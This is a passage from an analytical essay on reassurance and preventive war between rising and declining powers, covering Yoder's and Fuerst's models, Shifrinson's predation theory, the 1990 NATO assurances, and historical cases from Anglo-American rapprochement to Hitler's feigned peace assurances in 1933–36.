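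The declining state can instead make an early challenge more attractive. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) models a state that withdraws from a region, removing the constraints on its rival there. An aggressive rising state may then try to change the regional order. If the rising state holds back when it could easily have acted, its restraint is better evidence that it is benign. The declining state can then oppose an aggressive rival and accommodate a benign one. In the example, withdrawal prompts an aggressive state to act early if seizing the region now is worth over 0.4 more to it than seizing it later.

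Yoder argues that a state learns most from retrenchment if it withdraws early, while it is still strong, although people usually think of retrenchment as a last resort for states that have already declined severely. A state gains little from discovering its rival's hostility after it has lost the means to resist.

One objection to this strategy is that rivals will exploit the openings a withdrawal creates and inflict large losses on the state that withdraws. Graefrath (2024) disputes this conventional view in *The false peril of great power retrenchment*. In Yoder's model, an aggressive state reveals itself by exploiting the opening, but the declining state still bears the loss. The region must therefore be valuable enough to tempt an aggressive rival and dispensable enough for the declining state to risk. A patient rival may also recognise the test and wait, as it will whenever the region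 is worth less than the gains it expects later.

In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder compared both strategies, hedging and retrenchment, with four historical cases, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere before its rapprochement with the United States and its limited opposition to Germany in the 1890s. He found that the cases largely supported the models, but that leaders were mostly unaware that withdrawal or limited opposition could give them information. The strategies may therefore have revealed something about rivals without anyone having chosen them for that purpose. It remains unclear how well a government would do if it deliberately used them to test a rival.

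### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

In his 2026 article, Yoder argued that existing models of reassurance, including Kydd's, rest on assumptions that exaggerate how easy reassurance is. He compared reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it will fight unless it gets concessions. Scholars broadly agree that states can make threats more believable but disagree about whether states can do the same for good intentions. Yoder identified three barriers that affect reassurance more than threats.

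The shift in power itself affects how believable a rising state's threats and promises are. If a rising state is willing to fight over something today, it will probably be more willing when it is stronger, so growth makes its threats more believable. A rising state that cares little about the dispute also has good reason to back down for now rather than bluff. But growth makes promises of restraint less believable, because the weakness that keeps an aggressive state cooperative is temporary.

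This argument qualifies Yoder's earlier results. He still thinks cooperation can be informative enough to avert preventive war between states with compatible aims. But when power is shifting a lot, rising states with compatible aims and those with incompatible aims often don't act differently enough for the declining state to be sure which it faces, so some wasteful conflict short of war follows.

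The barrier of cost comes from the difference between tying one's hands and sinking costs. A leader who publicly promises to stand firm in a crisis may suffer at home for backing down, but one who means to stand firm never faces that penalty. Sunk costs, by contrast, fall on honest and dishonest states alike. Yoder finds that most of the signals of benign aims that scholars have proposed involve sunk costs. A state that cuts its army or passes up an easy conquest becomes more vulnerable to other enemies, even if it never wanted to attack the state it is trying to reassure. A trade or arms agreement is good evidence of benign aims only if it favours the other side, since an aggressive state would also sign one that favoured itself.

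Buying defensive weapons looks like a more promising way to reassure, because a state that has no wish to attack may lose little by going without offensive ones. But the declining state must be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is often impossible with the leading weapons of the time. If offensive weapons are more efficient, a benign state gives up security by buying only defensive ones. If defensive weapons are more efficient, many aggressive states will buy them too, so buying them is weak evidence of benign intentions.

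Support for international institutions is a similarly imperfect signal, because a rising state may share the declining state's goals and still let the stronger country bear the burden of pursuing them. In the late nineteenth century, Britain had trouble telling whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was simply benefiting from one that Britain maintained.

Tying hands is also harder when a leader is trying to reassure a rival. Voters who dislike a rival are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to it. Fearon observed, in work that Yoder cites, that a public commitment works less well over decades than in a short crisis because leaders and circumstances change.

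These costs weaken signals partly by discouraging benign states from sending them. Suppose, in the earlier example with a belief of 0.5, that only half of benign states make the conciliatory gesture. The gesture can then raise the belief to 0.86 only if no more than one aggressive state in twelve copies it, rather than one in six. Benign states that hold back also come under more suspicion, because the declining state's belief that they are benign falls from 0.5 to about 0.35.

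The remaining barrier is that the declining state may not know which of its rival's goals an action serves. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which could reflect a desire for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or fulfilment of a national identity. The United States cares much more about shipping and the military balance than about the islands themselves, so China has reason to stress identity whatever its real motive. Nazi Germany similarly presented its aggression in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

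A benign state can also look more hostile than it is. American assertiveness toward Britain in the late nineteenth century was a poor guide to the United States' broader aims. The two countries quarrelled over issues in the Western Hemisphere that were much more important to Americans than to the British. Once the United States had grown powerful enough to settle these disputes in its favour, the issues that remained were mainly wider ones on which the two countries largely agreed.

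States have less reason to disguise their priorities when they bargain with a known adversary. A state that wants concessions on the issue it values most has to say which issue that is. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

Yoder's comparison depends partly on which signals scholars have thought to study, and he concedes that how often states tie their hands or sink costs is an empirical question. His article makes a good case that reassurance will often require large sacrifices from honest states, but it does not measure how often those sacrifices are too large for them to make.

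### Timing, size and reversibility

A rising state's behaviour reveals more about its intentions as it grows strong enough to do what it wants, but by then the declining state has less power to respond. The declining state can get around this problem by retrenching early, which gives its rival freedom to act in one place while the declining state is still strong.

The rising state's patience also matters. Suppose that an aggressive state in the example gives the second period a weight of δ relative to the first. An open challenge is worth 0.6 + 0.1δ to it and waiting is worth 0.2 + 0.9δ, so it challenges at once if δ is below 0.5. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence of peaceful aims when a government is impatient, because an impatient aggressive government would probably have challenged already.

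Rivals can rarely be sure how patient a government is. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019) gives the example of Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. By 1890 Wilhelm had decided to seek colonies and build a fleet that could challenge the British navy, but his government concealed these ambitions until 1897 to stay on good terms with Britain. It then pursued them openly, even though Britain's growing troubles in southern Africa gave it reason to wait longer. Haynes attributes the change partly to the rise of the Social Democrats, which made Wilhelm want quick successes abroad to satisfy his supporters at home. Germany's aims had not changed, so its seven years of friendly policy had been poor evidence of them.

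Impatience can make signals clearer, but under some conditions in Haynes's model it leads benign states to hedge, which makes them harder to recognise. Under some conditions, uncertainty about patience as well as aims even widens the scope for cooperation.

The size of a signal has to match what an aggressive state would gain by faking it. That gain increases with the expected shift in power, so a gesture that would be convincing between two stable powers may mean little from a state about to double its strength. Demanding a bigger gesture may not help, because a benign state may be too afraid to make it. Containment can help by reducing the reward for deceit. In the version of Kydd's game with doubled gains and a trust level of 0.2, no signal could distinguish a benign state from an aggressive one. If containment cut the gain from exploitation from 4 to 2, any gesture of a size between 0.4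 and 0.67 would do so. A declining state that hedges moderately can thus reduce what a benign rival has to risk to show its aims.

Reversibility matters in a different way, because restraint that a state cannot undo may preserve peace even if it reveals nothing. Suppose the rising state destroys the weapons it would need to take more than 0.2 of the later prize, and that an aggressive state would have a chance r of rebuilding them in time. If the declining state keeps 0.8 today, peace is worth

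1.6 − 0.7(1 − b)r

When b is 0.5, peace is at least as good as war if r is at most 0.29. Even if the declining state is certain its rival is aggressive, peace remains the better choice if r is at most 0.14. Aggressive and benign states could both disarm in this way, and the declining state would not have to work out which it faced.

These models assume that a state keeps the type it starts with, so they leave out the danger that a later government will have different aims. Arms limits that are hard to undo would bind that government too. However, they would also leave a benign state weaker against other rivals, because it could not rebuild the weapons it gave up.

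## Shifrinson on when rising states hold back

Most models of reassurance are about whether a rising state with peaceful aims can convince its rival of them. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson asks whether a rising state wants to hold back in the first place. It can often gain by weakening a declining rival further, and if it intends to do so, it has no peaceful aims to signal.

In *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, Shifrinson (2018) set out to explain why rising states have treated declining great powers so differently. One example in *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, Shifrinson's essay on the book's argument, is Germany before 1914, which backed Austria-Hungary in its conflicts with Russia because it badly wanted Austria-Hungary to survive. In the early 1990s, by contrast, the United States worked to evict the Soviet Union from Central and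 Eastern Europe.

Shifrinson calls a policy of further weakening a declining great power "predation" and the opposite policy "support". In his predation theory, a rising state chooses between them based on its own security interests, not goodwill. A declining state treated gently therefore has to ask how long its rival's interests will stay the same.

### Usefulness and strength

In Shifrinson's theory, a rising state first considers the declining state's strategic value, meaning whether it could help against other great powers. The declining state has this value under four conditions. Another great power must threaten the rising state's continued growth, and the declining state must be in the right place to oppose that power. The declining state must also have some prospect of economic and military recovery, and some domestic group there must favour working with the rising state. If these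 conditions hold, the rising state has reason to offer support. If they don't, predation makes more sense, because helping would waste resources and might strengthen a state that could still get in its way.

The declining state's military posture then determines how assertively the rising state acts. A posture is robust if the declining state could deter an attack or make one unacceptably damaging to the attacker. When the declining state is useless as a partner, the rising state takes what it can at once if the declining state is weak, but shifts the balance of power slowly if it is well armed, for fear of provoking a crisis or war.

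A rising state also gives only limited help to a useful declining state with a robust military, because that state can defend itself and might drag its partner into its own quarrels. The rising state commits substantial resources only once that military has collapsed and other great powers might pick the declining state apart or win it over.

The two considerations produce four strategies:

| | Declining state has a robust military | Declining state has a weak military |
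|---|---|---|
| Useful against other great powers | Bolstering: limited, occasional help (United States toward Britain, 1945–46) | Strengthening: sustained and costly help (United States toward Britain from 1947) |
| Little use against other great powers | Weakening: gradual pressure (United States toward the Soviet Union in the 1980s) | Relegation: an all-out effort to remove it from the great powers (United States toward the Soviet Union in 1990) |

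Even relegation does not involve open military force. So a declining state may have much to fear from a rival that never plans to invade it, as in Fearon's model of preventive war.

The theory builds on the offensive realism of John Mearsheimer, who argues that great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. Shifrinson shares the premise, but he thinks a rising state can sometimes gain more security by supporting a declining rival. Rising states also fear the future, because the declining state might recover or a third power might recruit it as an ally.

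An earlier version of the theory, in Shifrinson's doctoral thesis, *Dilemmas of decline, risks of rise* (2013), used the number of great powers in the system instead of strategic value. Strategic value is more flexible, since it can explain why two rising states treat the same declining state differently. But it makes the theory harder to test, because judging whether a state is politically available as a partner requires interpreting its domestic politics, which is harder than counting great powers.

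### Britain after 1945

Britain came out of the Second World War as the weakest of three great powers. Its planners worried that it would soon be "Lepidus in the triumvirate with Mark Antony and Augustus", the weakest of Rome's three rulers. American and Soviet officials did not yet think there were only two great powers, and each government could imagine needing Britain against the other. The theory therefore predicts that both would support Britain, cautiously while its forces were strong and more actively once they weakened. In early 1947, the near-collapse of the British economy sharply reduced the country's military power in Western Europe and the Mediterranean.

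American policy fits the prediction well. In 1945 and 1946 the United States bargained hard over loans to Britain and refused a formal alliance. After the collapse, it gave Britain $3.2 billion of the $13 billion in the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid for European recovery, and let the British government help shape the terms. In 1948 American strategists took steps to protect the British Isles against the Soviet Union, and the NATO alliance followed.

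Most of the criticism of the book comes from a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, which Larson introduces in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*. One contributor, Stacie Goddard, argues that Britain became more valuable to the United States because Americans had come to agree that the Soviet Union was a threat to their existence. If she is right, a change in beliefs explains the policy at least as well as geography or the number of great powers. American opinion of Moscow was hardening at about the same time as British power declined, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the timing of the aid.

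More surprisingly, Shifrinson argues that the Soviet Union also tried to keep Britain a great power. His evidence includes memoranda written between early 1944 and the summer of 1945, in which the Soviet diplomats Maxim Litvinov, Andrei Gromyko and Ivan Maisky predicted conflict between Britain and the United States. Stalin also restrained the French and Italian communist parties and withheld support from communist insurgents in Greece, which Shifrinson reads as bolstering Britain. In early 1947, as British power gave way, the Soviet Union offered Britain a formal alliance as part of a plan to divide Europe into British and Soviet spheres. Moscow turned to predation only later that year, when Britain was no longer available as a partner.

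Larson finds this unpersuasive. She thinks Stalin left Western Europe and Greece alone because he wanted Britain to leave him alone in Poland. While Moscow was supposedly bolstering Britain, he was challenging it in the Mediterranean, where it had traditionally been dominant. The Soviet Union sought a base on the Turkish Straits, and until October 1946 it kept demanding a share of Italy's former colonies. Litvinov, one of the diplomats on whom Shifrinson relies, wrote to Stalin and Molotov that "to knock Britain down from her positions" they would need strong American support.

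Goddard has similar doubts about the later period. Shifrinson counts the founding of the Cominform, an organisation of communist parties, and the purges of Eastern European governments as moves against Britain, but to Goddard they look more like attempts to tighten control over the Soviet sphere after the Marshall Plan.

The Soviet half of Shifrinson's case is much weaker than the American half. The best evidence for his reading is the offer of an alliance, but that offer could also have served to split Britain from the United States. Stalin did hold back in some places, but quite possibly because that was his side of a bargain over spheres of influence.

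### The Soviet Union's decline

The United States rose in the 1980s largely because the Soviet Union was falling behind. Washington did not need Soviet help against any other great power, so Shifrinson's theory predicts predation throughout, at an intensity that depended on the strength of Soviet conventional forces.

In Shifrinson's account, President Reagan was more cautious in his first term than his rhetoric suggested, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and the stronger conventional forces in Central and Eastern Europe. He was also less accommodating in his second term than people remember. The second-term arms agreements, which many accounts describe as a sign of growing trust, were partly a way to exploit Soviet economic and military troubles. This strategy aimed to weaken the Soviet Union, but American officials avoided anything as direct as trying to break it up.

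The revolutions of 1989 removed the military obstacle. President George H. W. Bush's advisers reacted carefully when the Berlin Wall opened in November and did not try to bring down East Germany. Within a few months, as Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, they changed course. Officials planning at the start of 1990 thought that if Moscow resisted, they could remind it that its troops were "fast being pushed out of the region". From late January to October, the administration worked to unite Germany inside NATO, speed up the Soviet withdrawal and block any new European security system that might preserve Soviet influence. Bush also turned down Gorbachev's request for a loan of $15–20 billion.

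The United States softened its policy again in 1991, when several Soviet republics were demanding autonomy or independence. American officials now worried about a disorderly collapse and the safety of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and they continued to back Gorbachev over his rival Boris Yeltsin.

American policy became most predatory in 1990, after Gorbachev had spent years reforming his country and making unilateral concessions on arms. That timing is hard to reconcile with the view that American restraint was a response to Soviet goodwill. In *Partnership or Predation*, Shifrinson (2020) argues that his theory explains both the British and the Soviet cases better than theories based on ideology or economic ties. The timing supports him, at least against the theories based on ideology.

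Other parts of the case fit less well. Larson cites the account by Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who both served on the National Security Council staff at the time. They report that Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, decided to help Gorbachev succeed while securing arms agreements before the opportunity passed. They also say public pressure inside the two Germanies drove events. Larson adds that lower-level officials write most memoranda, so a memo may not show what a president wanted. Zelikow and Rice helped make the policy they describe, so their account also calls for some caution.

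Their most damaging detail is that the Soviet Union still had over 400,000 troops in East Germany in early 1990, which is hard to describe as a weak military posture. The theory can still hold if posture means the force a state could credibly use, since Moscow had shown in 1989 that it would not use its army to hold Eastern Europe. But then posture depends on a government's will as well as its weapons, and will is much harder to observe in advance.

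The softening in 1991 is another difficulty for the theory. The United States may have held back because Soviet power was still credible close to home and could hurt it. But if American officials mainly feared chaos and loose nuclear weapons, they held back because the Soviet Union was weak, which is the reverse of the theory's claim about posture.

### The assurances on NATO

The case also includes a famous dispute over reassurance. On 9 February 1990 Baker asked Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, with no American forces, or one tied to NATO with assurances that the alliance's jurisdiction "would not shift one inch eastward". Gorbachev replied that any expansion of NATO's zone was unacceptable and, by his account, Baker agreed. Since the mid-1990s Russian leaders have said that NATO broke a promise when it later admitted Eastern European states.

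No written agreement against NATO expansion exists, but Shifrinson concluded in *Deal or No Deal* (2016) that American officials gave informal assurances against it while keeping the option open and seeking to maximise American power in Europe.

Others deny that there was any such promise. Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues (2024), in *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*, discuss Mary Sarotte's history of the period. In the introduction to their commentaries, the editor maintains that Baker was talking about East German territory, that Gorbachev understood this, and that nobody at the meeting raised the question of other countries. Sarotte rejects what she calls the "betrayal myth" and points out that the final settlement on Germany allowed NATO to move east.

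Zelikow thinks the participants' words have not really been in dispute since 1995, though their meaning has. The most interesting document is an American record, dated 4 February, of Baker's talk with the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher. Genscher wanted to assure the Soviets that NATO would not extend to East Germany "nor anywhere else in Eastern Europe for that matter". Zelikow replies that Genscher expected both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led counterpart, to dissolve into a new European security system, so he was not describing the future borders of a NATO that would survive.

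Western officials were discussing a wider assurance five days before Baker met Gorbachev, but the record doesn't show that Baker gave one. Whatever Baker meant, a spoken assurance required almost no sacrifice from him, so by the standards of the signalling models it was poor evidence of what the United States would do later.

American policy soon changed. In *Eastbound and down*, Shifrinson (2020) used newly declassified papers to show that officials began to consider NATO enlargement seriously in 1990, earlier than most historians had thought. They held back into 1991 because they worried about the Soviet reaction. By April 1992, four months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Bush administration had decided to pursue enlargement. It aimed to prevent a Russian resurgence and to stop Western Europe from developing a security policy independent of the United States. Bush lost the election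 that year, and the Clinton administration reopened the question.

John Herbst, another contributor to the 2024 discussion, emphasises the countries that wanted to join NATO. He thinks Moscow's former clients had good reason to seek protection from Russia, because it was supporting separatists in Georgia and Moldova years before there was much public discussion of admitting particular countries. This is compatible with Shifrinson's evidence about Washington's motives, but it makes enlargement look less like simple predation.

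For a declining state, the timing of the US decision to expand NATO is more troubling than the dispute over Baker's words. Fear of a Soviet reaction had restrained the United States, and it decided to expand the alliance soon after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What this implies for preventive war

Shifrinson writes mainly about what rising states do and touches on preventive war only briefly. *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security* (Shifrinson 2018) suggests that a rising state might create the conditions for such a war by challenging a declining state assertively. It cites Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, whose conditions for preventive war are close to those in Levy's earlier work. A rising state may therefore hold back partly to avoid an attack. The further implications below are inferences from Shifrinson's theory.

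If a rising state holds back because the declining state is useful, its restraint can be credible even if nobody knows its type. In the first section's two-period example, fighting at once is worth 1.5 to the declining state. Suppose the rising state offers it the whole first prize, worth 1, but could leave it only 0.1 in the second period. Suppose also that a third power threatens the rising state, and that the declining state can help only if it keeps 0.7. If that help is worth more than 0.6 to the rising state, even a selfish rising state will leave the declining state 0.7. Peace is then worth 1.7 to the declining state, more than the 1.5 it would get from fighting, so it has no reason to attack.

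The weakness of this arrangement is that the third power may not remain a threat. If s is the chance that it will still be one in the second period, peace is worth 1.1 + 0.6s, so the declining state attacks unless s is at least two in three. Instead of guessing its rival's character, the declining state has to forecast the third power's strength and policy. That may be easier, since armies and alliances are more visible than intentions. But the forecast could still be wrong, and the Soviet Union saw Britain as a possible partner for at most about two years after the war.

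A declining state should be much less reassured by restraint that depends on its own military strength, because a rival that holds back only for fear of retaliation will stop once retaliation is no longer possible. This is the commitment problem again, and a declining state that understands it has more reason to fight while it is still strong. Copeland worried that a rival's aims might change as it grew or as new leaders took over. The events of 1989–90 suggest that restraint can end without such a change. On Shifrinson's account, the same president and advisers moved from caution to relegation in under three months.

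A declining state could try to preserve its strength, but heavy defence spending can hasten the economic decline it is meant to offset. Soviet leaders later suggested that defence might have taken as much as 20 percent of national income. A friendly rising state will also give a declining state less help if it stays strong. In a later dialogue on *Restraining Great Powers* and his own book, Shifrinson (2020) suggested to a critic, T. V. Paul, that a declining state should retrench when its rival has reason to support it and stand firm when its rival has reason to prey on it. A state that does the opposite risks "rivalry or worse".

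### Why neither Britain nor the Soviet Union struck

Two great powers declined sharply in these cases, and neither started a preventive war. Shifrinson's theory is about rising states, so the declining powers' reasons have to be inferred.

Britain in 1945–47 had little prospect of winning a war against either of its stronger rivals. Its economy was failing, and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American support was also a better remedy than war, because it made up for some of Britain's lost strength and offered protection against the Soviet Union, the rival Britain had more reason to fear. The rise of the United States therefore reduced the danger to Britain from the rise of the Soviet Union. This is probably the clearest case in which a declining state's usefulness made its decline bearable, although Britain's weakness might have been enough to keep the peace anyway.

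The Soviet Union had far greater means of fighting. Its nuclear arsenal made war with the United States ruinous but also protected the Soviet homeland from invasion. Losing Eastern Europe therefore severely reduced Soviet influence without bringing foreign armies to Moscow. A war also would not have removed the cause of Soviet decline. Germany in 1914 could hope to stop Russia's growth by defeating it, but the Soviet Union's main trouble was its own economy. Gorbachev was trying to reform that economy, and he wanted Western money and a smaller military burden to help him do so.

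The order of events may also have helped. The United States was cautious while Soviet forces were strong and pressed hardest once they were leaving. It therefore provoked the Soviet Union least when Soviet leaders were best able to respond with force. This sequence kept the peace partly because Soviet power fell so suddenly. If the Soviet government had foreseen in 1985 where it would stand in 1990, it would have had a much stronger motive to act, though nuclear weapons might still have stopped it.

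Neither case ended in preventive war, so the two can't show how much American or Soviet restraint contributed to peace. Each outcome has several explanations that might have been enough on their own.

### Objections and replies

Larson and Goddard praise the distinction between support and predation but complain that the book gives no clear criteria for telling them apart in practice. A state may strengthen or harm a rival while pursuing an unrelated goal, and its leaders may want something different from its officials. Goddard extends this criticism to the nineteenth century and finds it odd that Shifrinson classes American policy toward Britain as relegation.

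This objection matters for reassurance because even if a rising state has a selfish reason to support its rival, the rival may not notice. Scholars with access to many of the documents still disagree about whether Stalin was trying to help Britain in 1946, and the British government had to judge his policy at the time without those documents.

A different objection concerns the theory's policy implications. Wohlforth (2020), in *Not Necessarily Done When You've Won*, a contribution to the roundtable that *War on the Rocks* also published, admires the research but points out an implication that Shifrinson left unstated. If rising states are rational and want security, and predation theory describes what such states do, then the United States was right to press its advantage over the Soviet Union even though Gorbachev was cooperating. The same logic supports expanding NATO. By contrast, many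 other realists thought that America should leave Europe once the Soviet threat had gone. Wohlforth asks at what point China's rise would make Russia worth courting instead.

Taliaferro, another contributor, is less sure that rising states benefit from predation. Relegation pushed the Soviet Union out of the great powers but could not guarantee that Russia would stay out, and he traces some of Russia's later hostility to resentment over how the Cold War ended. He compares this danger to that of preventive war, which can also create unforeseen enemies. In his view, Russian leaders would have resented NATO continuing without them even if nobody had given any assurance about NATO's borders. Larson suggests that treating a declining state with respect and giving it some chance to lead would take fewer resources than propping it up, and might make it less eager for revenge.

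The roundtable included no response from Shifrinson, but he faced related questions in his exchange with Paul. Paul argued that the book neglected economic interdependence and attributed outcomes almost entirely to the rising state's strategy. A declining state can use its remaining strengths, as Russia has done with its nuclear weapons and its coercion of neighbours.

Shifrinson conceded that he had largely left out the declining state's strategy, and he presented his theory as a foundation for others to build on. He conceded less on trade, because economic ties had explained less of the variation in policy in his cases than military power had. Such ties might slow predation or reinforce support, but they could not produce cooperation when security concerns weighed against it. Copeland, by contrast, treats expectations of trade as a cause of war and peace in their own right. Shifrinson's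 main cases are a poor test of this disagreement, because the superpowers traded too little with each other for interdependence to restrain them.

### China and the United States

Shifrinson applied the theory to China in 2018 and was fairly optimistic. China is rising with Japan, India and Russia close by. In 2017, the economies of Australia, Japan, India and South Korea totalled $11.5 trillion in constant dollars, compared with China's $10.2 trillion. If China had to worry about such neighbours, it might find a declining United States useful and have reason to cooperate with it over the long term.

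He acknowledged that this would require a drastic change in American strategy, because the United States was then organising a coalition against China. Chinese leaders had begun to question the value of an American presence in Asia largely after the United States tightened its alliance with Japan in the late 1990s. Washington would have to be willing to work with Beijing against other countries, perhaps including its own allies. In return, it might ask for preferential economic access, an agreement on spheres of influence and less military competition.

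If China's neighbours failed to keep pace, the United States could become the only state preventing China from dominating its region, and China would then have reason to prey on it. Shifrinson still expected the predation to be cautious, because the United States had the stronger military and an economy large enough to sustain it. By 2020 he was describing China's existing policy as one of weakening the United States, in which Beijing gave way under American pressure in some disputes but worked to reduce American advantages over time.

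Goddard agreed that weakening was the likely policy but asked whether it might prepare the way for relegation later. The theory allows for this, since it predicts that weakening will give way to relegation if American military power in Asia fails. China could also combine strategies, staying cautious in general while pushing much harder on what it calls its core interests. That is harder to explain with the theory, which assigns one strategy to the whole relationship.

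The more hopeful part of the forecast depends heavily on China's neighbours. Shifrinson noted in 2018 that Russia and China might be aligning against the United States, although he thought a change in American policy could still divide them. If Russia stays on China's side, China has one less reason to value American help, and its restraint would depend more on American military power. An American government that expected to lose its military lead could then not count on China staying cautious for long afterwards.

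## Three histories of restraint, real and feigned

A rising state that cannot prove its intentions may still be able to limit its capacity to do harm. Fuerst's doctoral dissertation, *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (2010), starts from this possibility. In most accounts of the commitment problem, the rising state waits passively while its rival decides whether to attack. Fuerst objects that a rising state usually has some control over its own growth, for instance through its defence budget, and a strong interest in avoiding an attack.

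His model therefore lets the rising state act before its power grows. It can make a gesture that requires sacrifice but leaves its future strength unchanged, or a public promise that its leaders would suffer for breaking. It can also change how strong it will become, for example by capping its army.

What a rising state does depends mainly on how large the coming shift in power is compared with the losses from fighting. Suppose the two states' combined losses from war would equal 0.3 of the value of a disputed prize, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to grow by 0.5. The declining state would rather fight than accept a shift that large, so the rising state has reason to limit the shift to 0.3 or less. If the expected shift were only 0.2, the declining state would accept it, and the rising state would have no need to reassure anyone. It might then press for more, which Fuerst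 calls coercion. An attack comes when the shift is large but reassurance would hurt the rising state's leaders too much in other ways, usually at home.

Fuerst's main result is that rising states will often avert preventive action by reassuring their rivals, which makes power shifts less dangerous than the standard argument implies. Contrary to Kydd's view, costly gestures do not help in his model. Promises and arms limits work by reducing what the rising state could later gain from breaking a bargain, even if they reveal nothing about its aims.

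Fuerst tests the model on France and Germany before and after the Second World War. An older case that he does not study shows how peace can survive when the rising state offers very little.

### Britain and the United States, 1895–1903

Britain's acceptance of American power began with a border dispute between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland claimed a right to intervene, citing the Monroe Doctrine, which opposed European acquisitions in the Americas. *England in the Nineteenth Century*, a British history written in 1899, describes the disputed land as mainly jungle, with a rumour of gold, and says the situation looked very threatening in the winter of 1895–96. The British government stayed calm, American feeling cooled, and the two sides arranged an arbitration.

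They clashed again over a canal through Central America and the boundary of Alaska. The Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of 1901 secured the American right to a canal. In 1903 a tribunal settled the Alaska boundary largely in America's favour, after the British judge sided with the three Americans against two Canadians. *IV. Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* counts all three disputes as complete diplomatic victories for the United States, the natural result of its power and strategic advantage, and finds that they caused little resentment in Britain.

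The United States appears to have given up little. It accepted arbitration of Venezuela's border dispute with Britain, and in 1899 the arbitrators awarded Britain most of the land, but the land at risk was Venezuela's. In 1897 the Senate rejected a general arbitration treaty that would have covered later disputes. The American navy was also growing quickly, and by 1906 it ranked second in the world.

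An aggressive United States could have done all this too, and would gladly have taken the canal and the Alaskan coast by treaty, since a treaty was easier than a war. Its restraint toward Canada is better evidence that its aims were limited. Between 1899 and 1902, much of the British army was fighting in South Africa, and Canada was very hard to defend. The United States pressed for the canal in those years but made no move against Canada. Still, a patient aggressor might also have waited, because American power was going to keep growing.

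British leaders evidently came to think that war was very unlikely. In 1904 the government decided to drop preparations for war with the United States from its defence plans. But a government can stop planning for a war because it trusts the other side or because it has no hope of winning. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* describes Britain as overextended and already the weaker power in that region. France, Russia and, increasingly, Germany could have exploited an Anglo-American war. It would also have put Canada at risk without offering any plausible way to stop America's continental economy from growing.

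Fuerst's model thus implies that the United States did not need to reassure Britain. It pressed its claims and Britain gave way. Much of the effort to win goodwill came from Britain. Burton, in *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain*, highlights Britain's cordial attitude during the Spanish-American War of 1898, and notes that Roosevelt had recognised the value of British friendship before he became president in 1901.

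American conduct may have mattered more to Britain's decision to conciliate the United States in particular. Britain had to limit the number of its enemies because it faced other rivals, but those rivals don't fully explain why it chose to conciliate the United States. Geography is part of the reason, since an American fleet in the Caribbean threatened the British Isles much less than a German one across the North Sea. British leaders could also hope that American demands would stop once the disputes in the Western Hemisphere were over, and each year that the United States left Canada alone made that hope more reasonable. This is a modest role for reassurance, and Britain would probably have avoided war without it.

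### Germany and France, 1933–1936

Adolf Hitler's government gave its neighbours far more explicit assurances than the United States had given Britain. It also had much more reason to fear an attack. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned conscription and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, which bordered France and Belgium. Rearming would take years, during which France would have the stronger army.

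On 3 February 1933, four days after taking office, Hitler told German commanders that the riskiest time would come while Germany was building up its armed forces. That period would show whether France had statesmen. If France did, he said, it "won't give us time, but will attack us".

In public he talked constantly about peace. Ohio State University's *Hitler on peace* collects dozens of such statements from his speeches. Set beside Fuerst's chronology of German policy, they show how closely the assurances kept pace with rearmament:

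| Date | What Hitler said in public | What Germany did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1933 | Germany would sign any non-aggression pact, and would renounce offensive weapons if all other countries did | Had set up an air ministry and was enlarging its police forces |
| October 1933 | Germany would destroy its last machine gun if others did the same | Left the disarmament conference and the League of Nations |
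| January 1934 | Nobody in Germany wanted to threaten France's security | Signed a non-aggression pact with Poland |
| January 1935 | Germany had no more territorial demands on France | Introduced conscription two months later |
| March 1936 | Europe should have "twenty-five years of peace" | Had sent 22,000 soldiers into the Rhineland two weeks earlier |

The offers to disarm committed Germany to nothing, because they depended on every other country disarming too. The pact with Poland looked more like a sacrifice, because Hitler renounced force for ten years against a country whose border earlier German governments had refused to accept. But Poland was an ally of France, and peace with Poland left Germany with less to fear from the east while it rearmed. By early 1936, after the Polish foreign minister had reassured Hermann Göring, German leaders thought it extremely unlikely that Poland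 would intervene over the Rhineland. Hitler renounced the pact in April 1939 and invaded Poland that September. A peaceful German government would also have had good reason to sign the pact, so signing it was a case of pooling and gave little evidence of Hitler's aims.

In *Hitler's Secret Speech to Military Commanders (February 10, 1939)*, Hitler (1939) presented the moves of 1938 as the logical extension of decisions that Germany had begun to carry out in 1933. By 1939 he had an interest in making his successes look planned. His warning of February 1933 is better evidence, because he gave it before he knew how France would react.

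The speeches did not fool the French government for long. In February 1933 the prime minister, Edouard Daladier, asked the Senate how Hitler's foreign policy differed from that of his predecessors. By April French intelligence was warning that Germany was preparing for "a policy of military aggression", and in May Daladier wrote of a serious and constant threat to French security. Fuerst therefore looks for other reasons why France did not strike.

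The French public dreaded another war, and the Depression had left the state short of money. Daladier maintained that a balanced budget was the best guarantee of national security. Cabinets fell too often to keep to a policy, and Britain and the United States were pressing France to disarm. The army had prepared to defend the frontier and had no force ready to cross it. General Maurice Gamelin said that no offensive could begin until the twelfth day of mobilisation. He also warned that entering the Rhineland would lead to a war of attrition against 120 German divisions, a grossly exaggerated figure. French generals inflated German strength partly to get more money for their own forces.

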